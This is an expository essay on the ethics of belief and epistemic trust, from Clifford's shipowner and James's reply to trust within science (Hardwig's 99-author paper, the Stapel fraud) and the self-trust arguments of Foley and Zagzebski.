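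Clifford says that anyone who has accepted a statement from somebody else without testing it is "out of court", and that "his word is worth nothing at all". He is right if he means that a hundred people repeating one man are still one witness, but we can learn from a newspaper what an explorer measured. Clifford's own rule allows this, because it lets us believe what everybody says if we have good grounds for thinking that at least one person had the means of knowing. A careful report can provide such grounds even if the reporter wasn't on the expedition.

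### William James's reply

The American philosopher William James answered Clifford in a lecture to student philosophy clubs, which he published in 1896. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, he called Clifford a "delicious *enfant terrible*". James, in *The Will to Believe*, defends a right to believe without sufficient evidence in certain cases. He calls a choice between two hypotheses an option, and calls an option genuine if it has three features:

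- It is *live*, meaning that the person could really believe either hypothesis. James told his audience that a choice between becoming a theosophist and becoming a Muslim was probably dead for them, while a choice between agnosticism and Christianity was live.
- It is *forced*, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing.
- It is *momentous*, meaning that a great deal hangs on it.

James thinks a person may let his "passional nature" decide when an option is genuine and the evidence can't settle it. He was thinking mainly of religious faith.

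His deeper argument is that we have two aims in believing, to gain truth and to avoid error, and that they conflict. Someone who believed everything would miss no truths, and someone who believed nothing would make no errors. Suppose that a true belief is worth one point to you, a false one costs you *c* points, and withholding judgment scores nothing. If your credence in a claim is *p*, believing it scores on average

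*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If you think an error is exactly as bad as a truth is good, *c* is 1, and you should believe anything more likely than not. If you think an error is 99 times as bad, you should believe only what is more than 99% likely. James's point is that neither logic nor evidence tells you what *c* should be. He portrays Clifford as a man so afraid of error that he would never believe anything, which is unfair to someone who was willing to believe chemists and explorers. But he is right that Clifford puts a high price on error and does little to defend the price.

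James also describes cases in which a belief helps make itself true. A few robbers can rob a train full of passengers because each passenger fears that nobody will back him up if he resists. If each believed that the others would resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. Similarly, a man who waits for proof that someone likes him before he is friendly will probably never get it.

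Clifford wrote before James but has an answer to these cases. He says it is often our duty "to act upon probabilities", even when the evidence doesn't justify belief, because acting is how we get more evidence. A passenger can stand up in the hope that others will follow, and a man can be friendly before he knows how the other person feels. James might reply that people who merely hope tend to act half-heartedly and fail. That is plausible for some of these cases, though it is as much a psychological question as a philosophical one.

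James's argument doesn't excuse the shipowner. His option was live and momentous, but it wasn't forced, because he could have kept the ship in port and had her examined. Evidence could also have settled the question. James's examples concern risks that fall largely on the believer, or on people who stand to gain if he is right, whereas the owner risked the lives of people who knew nothing of his doubts.

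### Can anyone help what they believe?

Clifford and James both write as if people could control their beliefs. Ichikawa imagines offering you a million dollars to believe that he has a pet parrot. You might want to believe it, but you probably couldn't. You might say that he had a parrot, or buy parrot food, but neither would be believing it.

William Alston based an influential objection on the idea that belief is involuntary. We can blame people only for what they could have avoided. If we can't control what we believe, then no one has a duty to believe or not to believe anything, and the shipowner is not to blame for his belief.

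One reply is that people have what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* calls indirect voluntary control over their beliefs. The shipowner could not have dropped his belief on command, but he could have hired a surveyor, read the repair bills and stopped reassuring himself. Clifford seems to have had this in mind, since he titled the first part of his essay "The Duty of Inquiry" and stressed that the owner had worked himself into his conviction willingly. This duty is also not very demanding. The owner needed only to ask someone who knew about ships, whereas some philosophers think we owe it to others to think things through for ourselves.

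Alston thought this reply gave the wrong account of justified belief. A person may have inquired as well as anyone could expect and still hold a belief that his evidence doesn't support, perhaps because he grew up among people who all reasoned badly. He is blameless, but his belief is still a poor guide to the truth. This is a good reason not to define justification as freedom from blame. It is a weaker objection to Clifford, who wanted to know whether the owner had done something wrong.

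Another reply is that we can be responsible for beliefs without being able to choose them. Beliefs are our own because they come from our capacity to respond to reasons. If someone shows you the rot in a timber, your view of the ship should change, while no argument will change your heartbeat. On this view, we can criticise a person whose beliefs don't respond to evidence, much as we criticise someone who feels no regret after hurting a friend, though nobody can simply decide to feel it. Ichikawa adds that if causes outside our control ultimately produce everything we do, an argument like Alston's would also rule out duties about actions. Few philosophers accept that conclusion, and someone who believes in duties about belief can resist Alston's argument in the same ways.

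Basu adds that beliefs differ. Seeing that a wall is white may be close to a reflex, but the owner's belief in his ship took effort over some time, and he wanted to have it. If any beliefs are open to blame, beliefs like his are.

### What the owner should have known

The duty of inquiry raises a question about people who never had doubts to stifle. Suppose another owner's ship is rotten, but he has heard nothing against it because he has never asked. His belief that it is safe may fit all the evidence he has, but most people would still say that he should have known it was rotten.

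In *Should have known* (2017), Sanford Goldberg tries to explain this "should" by what other people are entitled to expect. You should have known something if you don't know it and others have, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what you know that you could meet only by knowing it. Goldberg argues that this can be true even of someone whose evidence at the time gave her no way of knowing. Passengers may be entitled to expect an owner to know the state of his ship even in a port where few owners do, because these expectations are not predictions. Goldberg's *Normative expectations in epistemology* (2021) includes expectations that people will have completed certain inquiries or consulted experts.

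The standard example is a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because she has not read the research that points to bacteria. Her patients are entitled to expect her to keep up with the literature. Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified, even though it may fit everything she has read. A strict evidentialist would say that her belief is justified but that she is a careless doctor.

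Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, examines Goldberg's principle that your belief can be no more justified than it would be if you also had the evidence you should have had. Suppose that what the owner has seen makes it 99% likely that his ship is sound, and that an unopened surveyor's report on his desk would lower this to 60%. On Goldberg's principle, his belief is already no better justified than it would be if he had read the report. Benton finds this odd, because reading the report should surely lower his justification, yet the principle implies that the unread report has already lowered it. He also objects that some reasonable expectations carry no obligation. If a professor always returns her reviews within a week, editors will expect the next one within a week, but she breaks no rule if it takes ten days.

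Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, objects that people sometimes expect the wrong things. In a society that doesn't expect anyone to listen to victims of sexual assault, Goldberg's account seems to imply that people are allowed to ignore what those victims say. Similarly, if owners, crews and passengers were all used to uninspected ships, an owner who didn't inspect his ship would violate nobody's expectations, but his passengers would still drown. His duty to inspect seems to come from what can happen to them, whatever they expect.

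### Two hundred passengers and a 1% risk

Some philosophers think that the stakes affect how much evidence a belief requires. Suppose the shipowner and a man about to row across a shallow pond each have evidence that makes it 99% likely that his boat will stay afloat. It seems natural for the rower to say "I know she's sound" and get in, but much less natural for the shipowner to say the same and cancel the inspection. These philosophers argue that if you know something, you may act on it. The shipowner may not act on his belief, so he doesn't know, although the rower knows on equally good evidence. This view is called pragmatic encroachment, because practical matters encroach on a question that would otherwise depend only on evidence.

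On this view, Clifford was right to condemn his shipowner and his agitators, because so much depended on what they believed, but wrong to judge all beliefs as severely. *An Inductive Risk Account of the Ethics of Belief* (Axtell, 2019) takes a similar view, following James, and treats responsible believing as responsible management of risk.

The weak step is the claim that if you know something, you may act on it. A pilot who filled the tanks herself an hour ago may know they are full, and should still go through her checklist. If so, stakes change what she has to do but not what she knows. It is also strange that two people with the same evidence would differ in what they know only because one of them has more to lose.

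Fortunately the owner doesn't need to settle this. Suppose he has 200 passengers and there is a 1% chance that the ship will sink with everyone on board. The expected loss, which is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is

200 × 0.01 = 2 lives.

An owner who is 99% sure that each of his ships is sound should expect to lose one in a hundred, along with all 200 people on it. If an inspection would catch nine dangerous faults in ten, it would save an average of 1.8 lives per ship and require some money and a few days' delay. So he must inspect a ship even if he believes, and is right to believe, that she is sound.

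The duty has limits. If a recent and thorough survey has brought the risk down to one in a million, the expected loss is 0.0002 lives, and the shipowner can reasonably let the ship sail without another survey.

The calculation also shows what was wrong with the original owner's belief. He talked himself into complete conviction, and if he puts the chance of sinking at zero, his expected loss is 200 × 0 and an inspection looks like a waste of money. The doubts he stifled would have given him a reason to inspect. Clifford exaggerates when he says that nobody can condemn the action without condemning the belief, but in this case the belief led directly to the drownings.

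### Believing, dismissing and repeating a warning

Suppose a carpenter who has worked in the hold tells the owner that the ship won't survive the crossing. If the carpenter is as reliable as the speaker in the opening section, his warning raises the chance of sinking from 1% to about 8.3%. The owner may still think the carpenter is probably wrong, but the expected loss has risen from two lives to nearly seventeen.

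Whether the owner should believe the carpenter depends on Clifford's three requirements. The carpenter has been in the hold, so he has had the opportunity to know. He may be hoping for a repair contract, which bears on his honesty, or he may have mistaken a stain for rot, which bears on his judgment. If he adds that every ship from the same yard will sink within ten years, he is talking like the whaler, and the owner can believe him about the timbers without believing him about the other ships.

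Suppose the owner decides that the carpenter is a liar and gives his warning no weight. The owner's estimate of the risk returns to 1%, where the expected loss was two lives and he already had to inspect the ship. Rejecting the warning only undoes the increase it caused in his estimate, and gives him no evidence that the ship is safe.

People can also dismiss a warning for bad reasons. In one of Ichikawa's examples, Al asks a stranger, Mitch, whether an office will be open at 4:30. Mitch knows that it will and says so, but Al hears his working-class accent and decides not to rely on him. Ichikawa thinks Al both treats Mitch unfairly and makes a mistake about what to believe. Clifford's principle can't explain that mistake, because it only forbids belief, and a person who suspends judgment about everything never breaks it. An owner who dismissed the carpenter's warning because it came from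 a workman could claim to have obeyed the principle, at least if he had formed no belief that the ship was safe.

Passengers who hear about the carpenter's warning have to decide whether to pass it on. If they tell others that the ship is rotten, they vouch for something they can't know, because they haven't been in the hold, and if twenty of them do it, people on the quay may think there are twenty witnesses. If they say instead that a carpenter who worked in the hold told them he saw rot, they report only what they heard, and listeners can go and question him. The difference matters to the owner, who could be ruined by a false rumour, and to emigrants who have sold their homes to pay for the crossing. The agitators on Clifford's island were sincere, but they would have done much less harm if they had said where their suspicions came from and how little they had checked.

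## A physics paper with 99 authors: trust inside science and trust in science

Clifford was willing to believe a chemist partly because the chemist could have done the experiment himself. In parts of modern science, no one could do the experiment alone. Hardwig's example in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a 1983 paper in *Physical Review Letters* that reported how often a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form. The paper was about three and a half pages long and had 99 authors.

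One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig how they did the work. It took about 50 person-years to build the equipment and improve the Stanford accelerator. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team divided into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 promising events and found 47 involving charm. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

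Bugg said that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machinery. Even a physicist with the skill and the years to do all three would have wasted that time, because Bugg expected another team to have a better technique within three years.

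### Who knows the result?

Hardwig starts with two people, A, who has evidence for a claim, and B, who has none but has good reason to think that A does. Hardwig says that B then has good reason to believe the claim too, even if B could not understand A's evidence. Otherwise we would have to call most beliefs in a complex society irrational, and it would be strange if people became less rational as their society learned more.

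He also says that B's reason is not evidence for the claim itself. Suppose A has studies showing that laetrile, a supposed cancer drug, does not work. The case against laetrile gets no stronger when B learns that A has the studies. If people are citing one another, somebody at the end of the chain must have looked at the evidence.

This is harder to accept, because a reliable speaker's "yes" made a claim more probable in the opening section's calculation, and most philosophers would call anything that does so evidence. Hardwig's example shows that A's studies and A's word are not independent, so someone who has read the studies learns little more from hearing A's conclusion. Hardwig anticipates the objection and replies that, whatever we call B's reasons, they depend on A's. If the studies were worthless, B's good opinion of A could not make up for that. The rest of his argument needs only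 this dependence.

He then argues that scientists depend on one another in the same way. They don't repeat a colleague's experiment "unless the experiment is important and something seems fishy about it". A physicist is therefore a layperson about much of physics. Hardwig describes a small research community like this:

- A knows *m*.
- B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true, so is *o*.
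- D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that if *n* and *o* are true, so is *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

In an experiment like Bugg's, *m* could be the readings from the beam and *o* the amount of light that passed through the detector, which C works out from those readings. B counts the charm events in the photographs to get *n*. D combines *n* and *o* to get the published rate, *p*, and E reads the paper. Suppose there is no other way to find out *p*, and nobody has checked anyone else's part. Does anyone know *p*?

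If D or E does, a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. If neither does, perhaps only the five of them together know it, so that D may say "we know" but not "I know". The second answer keeps the old idea that whoever knows a thing must have the evidence for it, but makes the knower a group instead of a person. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. He notes that a philosopher could avoid the choice by denying that cooperative research ever produces knowledge, but he finds that unattractive.

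The second option suits D better than E. The 99 authors can naturally say "we know", but someone who has only read about the result contributed nothing to it, and it is unclear why she should belong to the "we". The option also leaves open what an individual may believe. A physicist planning the next experiment has to decide whether to build on this one, and it doesn't help her much that a community knows the answer if she can't tell whether she does.

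The first option is easier to accept if testimony can be evidence, because D and E then have evidence, though mostly about their colleagues. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, defends a version of this option on which an individual can gain knowledge through trust if that trust is sensitive to signs that something is wrong. On this view, D knows *p* only if she would probably have noticed if C had been careless.

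Some scientists do watch for such signs. Rolin's *Trust in Science* describes Susann Wagenknecht's study of research groups, whose members seldom believed a colleague on trust alone. They questioned one another and compared the answers with what they already knew. Wagenknecht calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague translucent if she could have done his work herself, and opaque if she lacks the skill. Questioning should work much better when the dependence is translucent. In Bugg's team, a physicist who had analysed one batch of photographs could ask sensible questions about another batch, but may not have known what to ask about the accelerator.

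### Character or policing

In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig asked what makes it reasonable for C to think that A has good reasons. According to Rolin, his answer was A's character. A must be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of what he knows. Hardwig counted competence as partly a matter of character because it takes self-discipline to learn a field and keep up with it. C doesn't have the evidence about the beam, so she has to rely on her trust in A instead.

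The philosopher Michel Blais had already replied to the first paper, in *Epistemic Tit for Tat* (1987). He argued that scientists need not rely on one another's character, because it is in their interest to be honest as long as their colleagues detect and punish cheating. He took the idea from game theory, where a player using the tit for tat strategy in a repeated game cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

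Suppose two researchers exchange results. Each gets 3 points if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over ten rounds with a partner who plays tit for tat, an honest researcher gets 30 points. Someone who always cheats gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. With such a partner, self-interest is enough reason to be honest.

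However, this assumes that the partner notices at once. If it takes her *k* rounds to notice, the cheat gets

5*k* + (10 − *k*) = 10 + 4*k*,

which is more than 30 whenever *k* is greater than 5. A cheat who escapes notice for most of his career does better than an honest colleague, even if his punishment is certain once he is caught.

The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for years without being caught, often for experiments he claimed to have run on behalf of colleagues and students. In 2012 committees from the three universities where he had worked reported fraud in 55 publications. All of them had gone through the usual checks, and other researchers had cited them.

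Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* describes how one professor became suspicious. Stapel told him he had run some studies and found a link between awareness of the financial crisis and generosity. "Everything worked really well," the professor recalled wryly. When he examined the data, he found inconsistencies that confirmed his suspicions. According to a 2013 account in the *New York Times Magazine*, he then consulted a senior colleague in the United States, who told him he had no obligation to report it. Two graduate students persisted, and one of them found two nearly identical rows in other data sets that Stapel had supplied. They took their findings to the head of department, though they feared he would side with Stapel, his friend. Stapel lost his post in 2011.

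Blais can point out that the system did catch Stapel and punished him severely. We also can't tell from one fraud how many others the fear of exposure has prevented. But it was people close enough to see the raw data who caught him, not journals or reviewers, and the students had more to lose by speaking than by keeping quiet. If everyone in the department had acted only from self-interest, the fraud might have lasted longer, which fits Hardwig's remark that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions."

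Rolin also reports Karen Frost-Arnold's objection that accounts like Blais's unrealistically assume that colleagues always detect cheating and always punish it effectively. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is original and well argued, but they cannot audit every stage of the research. Journals and universities may also be slow to act. *Segregate assessment of data validity from the more complex issue of fraud* points out that a journal has little incentive to publish papers that question its own earlier ones, and that a university may have money and reputation invested in the results.

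More surveillance is not an obvious remedy. Frost-Arnold thinks some scientists would take it as disrespect and behave worse. Whitbeck, in *Trust and the Future of Research*, accepts that surveillance might reduce dishonesty, but says it will damage the moral climate of research if it only instils fear. She wants supervisors to help researchers avoid the self-deception that can leave them desperate enough to cheat. Rolin concludes, more plausibly, that policing and character supplement each other. Policing makes it less risky to trust a colleague you hardly know, but someone still has to be willing to report what they find.

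### Relying on a person and trusting one

Blais's scientists can rely on one another's results, but it is doubtful that they trust one another. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in 1986. Trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards you, so you may feel betrayed if they let you down, whereas you can only be disappointed by someone you merely rely on.

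Irzik and Kurtulmus, in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, give the example of a dictator who fears that his aide will poison him, so he drinks water only if the aide drinks from the same source. He is confident that the water is safe because his aide thinks so, but he doesn't trust the aide. Similarly, if we expect scientists to tell the truth only because lying would ruin them, we are relying on their self-interest.

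Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trust from reliance differently and argues that science can do without trust altogether. On his account, you trust a speaker if you assume that she has good reasons for what she says. You rely on her if you assume only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters to hit the ball, but he would be foolish to assume that they will, because even the best fail more often than they succeed. A scientist can build on a colleague's result in the same way, treating it as something that might well be true.

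Machery discusses the head of a laboratory who found that a postdoctoral researcher had invented the data behind an apparently groundbreaking discovery. She had stopped reviewing his original data after his exciting early results, and she later wrote that her "deepest beliefs had been shaken". Machery advises her to continue doing research, choosing collaborators on good indications of their competence and intentions, but not to go back to trusting or assume that they are right.

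The two distinctions classify some cases differently. If the aide said the water was safe, and the dictator was sure of it because the aide had to drink it too, Machery would count this as trust and Irzik and Kurtulmus would not. Baier's distinction concerns the speaker's motives and explains why the head of the laboratory felt betrayed. Machery's concerns how much the hearer assumes and is more useful for deciding what she should do next.

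But reliance alone doesn't answer Hardwig's question about who knows the result. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten independent steps by ten people, and each step is 95% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That may be enough to plan another experiment, but not to announce the conclusion as a fact. Machery accepts that knowledge is rare in science outside its more mature branches. Someone who thinks the 99 physicists did find something out has to explain how trusting one another or checking could make them more confident than the ten people in this example.

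### What makes the public's trust well placed

A member of the public is further from the evidence than any of the 99 authors. Wilholt (2013), in *Epistemic Trust in Science*, argues that she has to rely on more than scientists' honesty and competence, because scientists also have to decide which errors to risk, and they can't decide that from the evidence alone.

Imagine that a laboratory is testing 1,000 chemicals, 100 of which are harmful. It can use either of two thresholds for calling a chemical dangerous:

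| Threshold | Harmless chemicals wrongly flagged | Harmful chemicals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 of 900 | 40 of 100 |
| Lenient | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 |

The lenient threshold causes 81 more false alarms but 30 fewer misses. It is the better choice if missing a harmful chemical is more than 2.7 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That depends on how much a sick child matters compared with the loss of a useful product, and no further experiment will settle it. Two honest and competent laboratories could therefore reach different verdicts on the same chemical. Wilholt concludes that when we fully trust someone as a source of information, we also rely on her having the right attitude to the possible consequences of her work.

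Having scientists report only probabilities and let others choose the threshold would reduce the problem but not remove it. Scientists would still have to decide how many animals to test, which doubtful readings to discard and when to stop looking. Each choice makes some errors more likely than others, and few readers of the final probability could correct for the effects of these choices.

Irzik and Kurtulmus build on Wilholt's argument by distinguishing basic trust from enhanced trust. You have warranted basic trust in scientists as the source of a claim only if four conditions hold:

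- The scientists believe the claim and communicate it to you honestly, leaving out nothing crucial. They may do this through the media.
- You take their saying so as a strong reason to believe it, though other reasons can outweigh it.
- The claim comes from reliable research.
- You rely on them because you have good reasons to think that the research is reliable and that they are being honest.

The public as a whole has warranted trust when enough of its members do.

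The third condition makes warranted trust partly a matter of fact. Someone with excellent but misleading grounds for thinking a study reliable has misplaced her trust, though she is not at fault. But the condition doesn't require the claim to be true. *Misplaced trust in expertise* gives the example of the astronomer Schiaparelli, who reported in the 1870s that straight lines covered the surface of Mars. He was wrong, but his claim was reasonable by the standards of the time, so people who believed him did not misplace their trust. Percival Lowell later claimed that the lines were strips of vegetation beside irrigation ditches dug by intelligent aliens. Astronomers at the time recognised that he had no adequate grounds for this, and people who believed Lowell did misplace their trust.

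The fourth condition puts a burden on laypeople, who usually can't judge the research. Irzik and Kurtulmus follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in saying that laypeople can judge the researchers instead. They can look at qualifications and standing in the field, at any history of misconduct, at whether the researchers share their data and answer criticism, and at whether academies of science have announced a consensus. They can also look for conflicts of interest, which matter especially when a company reports on the safety of its own product. None of these signs is conclusive, and Stapel would have looked trustworthy by most of them until 2011.

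People can also reasonably demand different amounts of evidence. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated. Irzik and Kurtulmus say African Americans may therefore be justified in asking for more evidence of a medical researcher's goodwill than people without that history would.

Enhanced trust adds Wilholt's point, so it also requires scientists to take account of the public's expectations about which errors to risk. Irzik and Kurtulmus test this on the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A health agency weighs errors for a whole population, and will worry about outbreaks if parents refuse the vaccine on a mistaken suspicion. A parent may care mostly about her own child, who gets some protection even without the vaccine if the other children in the school have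 had it. She might want the agency to take a weak suspicion of harm more seriously than it does. Even if she believes its scientists are honest and careful, they do not balance the risks as she would. Irzik and Kurtulmus conclude that enhanced trust may be hard to achieve where individual and collective interests diverge. Basic trust is still possible, and here it is enough to show her that the autism claim is unfounded.

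### How much people trust scientists, and how often findings hold up

Survey evidence suggests that the public still trusts scientists, contrary to what many commentators assume. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people. They measured trust with twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, goodwill and openness, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62, and no country's average fell below the midpoint of 3. People rated scientists' ability highest. While 78% thought scientists qualified to do important research, 57% thought most of them honest, and only 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views.

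The figures were also steady in the United States, where *Misplaced trust in expertise* reports that 76% of adults were confident in 2016 that scientists work in the public's best interests, and 77% were in 2021, during the pandemic. It argues that misconceptions persist partly because people who do trust experts pick the wrong ones.

Surveys like these measure how much people trust scientists, but not whether scientists deserve it. An average of 3.62 would be too high if most published research were wrong. In replication projects, researchers repeat published studies to see whether they get the same result. These projects bear directly on whether scientists deserve trust, because they test the third of Irzik and Kurtulmus's conditions.

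In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repetitions found one. A larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026), retested 274 findings from 164 papers. For about 55% of the findings, the new study found a significant effect in the same direction. The new effects were typically less than half the size of the originals.

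A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since the new study may have been flawed or may have tested different kinds of people. But someone who knows only that a result in these fields appeared in a respectable journal should give it roughly even odds of holding up. She can be much more confident in a result once several independent teams have found it, for the same reason that a second independent witness raised the probability sharply in the opening section.

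These figures come from the social and behavioural sciences and are weak evidence about particle physics, where later teams often need to measure the same quantities again, with better instruments, for their own purposes. If Bugg was right that another group would improve on his team's measurement within three years, a serious mistake by one of the 99 would probably have come to light even if no one had suspected a colleague.

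## A father who will not believe his son is dead: does trusting oneself commit one to trusting others?

The physicists who measured charmed particles relied on colleagues whose work they couldn't check. Each of them also relied on their own eyes, memory and reasoning, which nobody can check without using them. Some philosophers argue that if you trust yourself without proof, you can't consistently demand proof before you trust anyone else.

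The case of a grieving father whose son is away at war tests one version of this argument. He receives a great deal of information that his son has died, but he can't believe it and knows he never will, whatever anyone shows him. He can make his beliefs consistent only by distrusting the letter from the army, his son's friends and everyone else who tells him the same thing. If he does this thoroughly, his mind will be at peace.

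Hardly anyone would call it rational for a father to refuse to believe that his son is dead. Alex, Joly Chock and colleagues (2017), in *A Review of Linda Zagzebski's Epistemic Authority*, argue that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has trouble explaining why it isn't. In the book they review, she says that being rational is doing better what people do naturally. One thing people do naturally is remove conflicts, which she calls dissonance, among their own beliefs, feelings and desires, and the father has done this by refusing to believe.

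### Why nobody can avoid self-trust

If you wonder whether your memory is reliable, you could compare your memories of last summer with your diary. But you would need your eyes to read it and your memory to know what the words mean. A psychologist could test you, but you would have to understand her verdict and decide whether to believe it. Every test of your faculties uses some of them, a problem called epistemic circularity.

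Descartes argued in his *Meditations* that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true, because a good God would not deceive him, but he relied on clear and distinct perception to prove that God existed. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, thinks that no argument for the reliability of reasoning can escape this circle. Anyone who follows an argument relies on the ability to see that one step follows from another, and on short-term memory to keep the steps in mind. A proof by pure reason that eyesight is reliable is at least conceivable, but Fricker accepts that we can't have one.

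Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), tries to explain why trusting our faculties is still reasonable. Fricker finds an argument for this implicit in his discussion. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and nobody can form beliefs without using her faculties, so using them can't be forbidden. Foley adds that a responsible person then uses her faculties to examine her own beliefs and methods, and corrects what looks wrong. If she can't fault the resulting picture of the world on reflection, she has done as well as anyone can.

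None of this guarantees truth, and Foley admits that a brain in a vat could pass his test. The argument from impossibility is also weak, as Fricker points out, because showing that something isn't forbidden doesn't give a reason for it. Reflection may also lower a person's confidence in herself, for example if she reads psychological studies of common mistakes in reasoning.

Zagzebski starts from a smaller example. You seem to remember turning off the sprinklers, then you hear them come on, and you drop the memory without a thought. She treats this as the model for harder cases, including the person who discovers circularity and wants a proof she can't have. Zagzebski thinks the most rational response is for this person to believe that her faculties will get her to the truth, feel confident in them and act accordingly, because any other response leaves more conflict.

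Matthew Benton asked why losing trust wouldn't be better, since the person has learned that she lacks something she rationally wants. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, replied that the person may go on wanting the proof, and conceded that people can live with some dissonance. But Zagzebski argued that if the person's whole mental life depends on satisfying that desire, it will collapse, whereas trust lets her carry on with a more realistic idea of her position. Zagzebski doesn't claim to have refuted the sceptic.

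### Foley on other people's opinions

Foley distinguishes three attitudes to what other people think. The traveller who asked a stranger the way to her hotel could have taken any of them:

- An *egotist* takes nobody's word for anything. She might let the man show her the route on a map and judge it for herself, but his saying "three blocks" would count for nothing.
- An *egoist* takes his word only if she has evidence that he is an especially good guide on this matter.
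- A *universalist* believes him unless she has a reason not to, even if she knows nothing about him.

Egoism resembles local reductionism, and universalism resembles anti-reductionism, except that Foley is concerned with what people believe, whether or not they say it. Egotism is hard even to state consistently. As Fricker points out, an egotist who admits that her doctor knows she is short of iron has admitted that she is short of iron, so she can hardly credit other people with any knowledge that she lacks.

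Foley bases his defence of universalism on two facts. The first is that other people have shaped most of my opinions. I took in many beliefs from parents, siblings and teachers without much thought, and formed the rest against that background. The second is that other people have much the same intellectual equipment as I do. As evidence of this similarity, *Universal Intellectual Trust* (2005) cites a genetic study suggesting that all modern humans descend from a breeding stock of no more than 10,000 people. If I think my opinions are mostly accurate, and I know that other people's come from similar minds under similar influences, I risk inconsistency unless I give theirs some trust too.

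He acknowledges that this depends on how human beings happen to be. It gives no reason to trust the alien notebook in Lackey's case, because the reader has no idea how aliens think or who taught them.

The argument works well against someone who trusts her own upbringing but not the people who brought her up, because if they were mostly wrong, so is she. It gives her less reason to trust a stranger she meets today. Fricker notes that on one reading, shared influences give you a reason to trust only people who shared your upbringing. Shared influences also make agreement weaker evidence, since my neighbour and I may both have got a belief from the same schoolbook.

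Fricker's main objection is that the comparison with oneself is unnecessary. Using your eyes and memory, you build up a picture of the world in which bus drivers know their routes and your uncle exaggerates. You trust the driver because of what you have learned about drivers, and it hardly matters how much his mind resembles yours. She concludes that nobody is rationally required to trust other human beings as such, and that we have to find out whom to trust and about what. This is convincing for adults, but it has the same difficulty with children as her local reductionism.

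### Zagzebski's argument

Zagzebski relies less on where our opinions come from and more on what we value in ourselves when we try to get things right. Her argument, which she sketches in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2013) and develops in the book, goes roughly like this:

1. I naturally want the truth, and I naturally believe that I can get it.
2. I have no non-circular proof that my faculties lead to the truth, so I have to trust them.
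3. I have most reason to trust them when I am conscientious, which means using them as well as I can to get the truth.
4. When I use them conscientiously, I discover that other people have the same faculties and the same desire, and that some of them are conscientious too.
5. I should treat like cases alike.
6. So the fact that another person believes something always gives me some reason to believe it, and a stronger reason if she is conscientious.

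Zagzebski (2007), in *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy*, had already argued that epistemic egoism is incoherent in each of the three degrees she distinguished. The egoist says she wants the truth. But if she prefers her own opinion to that of someone equally able, equally careful and in the same position to know, her only basis for the preference is that the opinion is hers.

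From here Zagzebski moves to authority. She thinks it is reasonable to adopt another person's belief if I conscientiously judge that it will survive my own later reflection better than what I would work out for myself. She also thinks that such a belief should preempt my own reasons. She appeals to survival because nobody can step outside their own mind to compare a belief with the world. The best anyone can do is see whether the belief keeps fitting their other beliefs, memories, perceptions and feelings as new ones arrive, and she describes believing something as making a bet on one's future reasons.

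The sixth step is weaker than it may seem. Fricker reads Foley's universalist as entitled to believe outright what another person believes, absent defeaters. Zagzebski says only that another person's belief always gives us some reason to share it, which other reasons may easily outweigh. Charity Anderson objected that this will rarely change what anyone believes, since most people aren't conscientious most of the time. Zagzebski answered that the attitude matters even when universalists and egoists reach the same verdict. A universalist treats other people as innocent until proven guilty, while an ordinary egoist asks them to prove their innocence.

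### The step from me to you

Suppose Anne offers you a cupcake if you trust yourself, and you do. Joe's faculties are much like yours. Anne Baril, who invented the example in her review of Zagzebski's book, says the offer gives you no reason to trust Joe, because nobody has offered you a cupcake for trusting him. She thinks the same is true if your reward for trusting yourself is peace of mind. A reason to trust yourself is also a reason to trust someone like you only if it has to do with what you have in common.

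Baril adds in a note that needing to trust yourself gives you no more reason to trust Joe than the cupcakes did. Without self-trust you could form no beliefs at all, but you can suspend judgment about what Joe thinks and carry on. In one of Fricker's examples, you are running from a predator and the only way across a ravine is a rickety bridge. It makes sense to rely on the bridge without evidence that it will hold, because you will certainly die if you stay. That gives you no reason to cross an identical bridge the next day, when nothing is chasing you.

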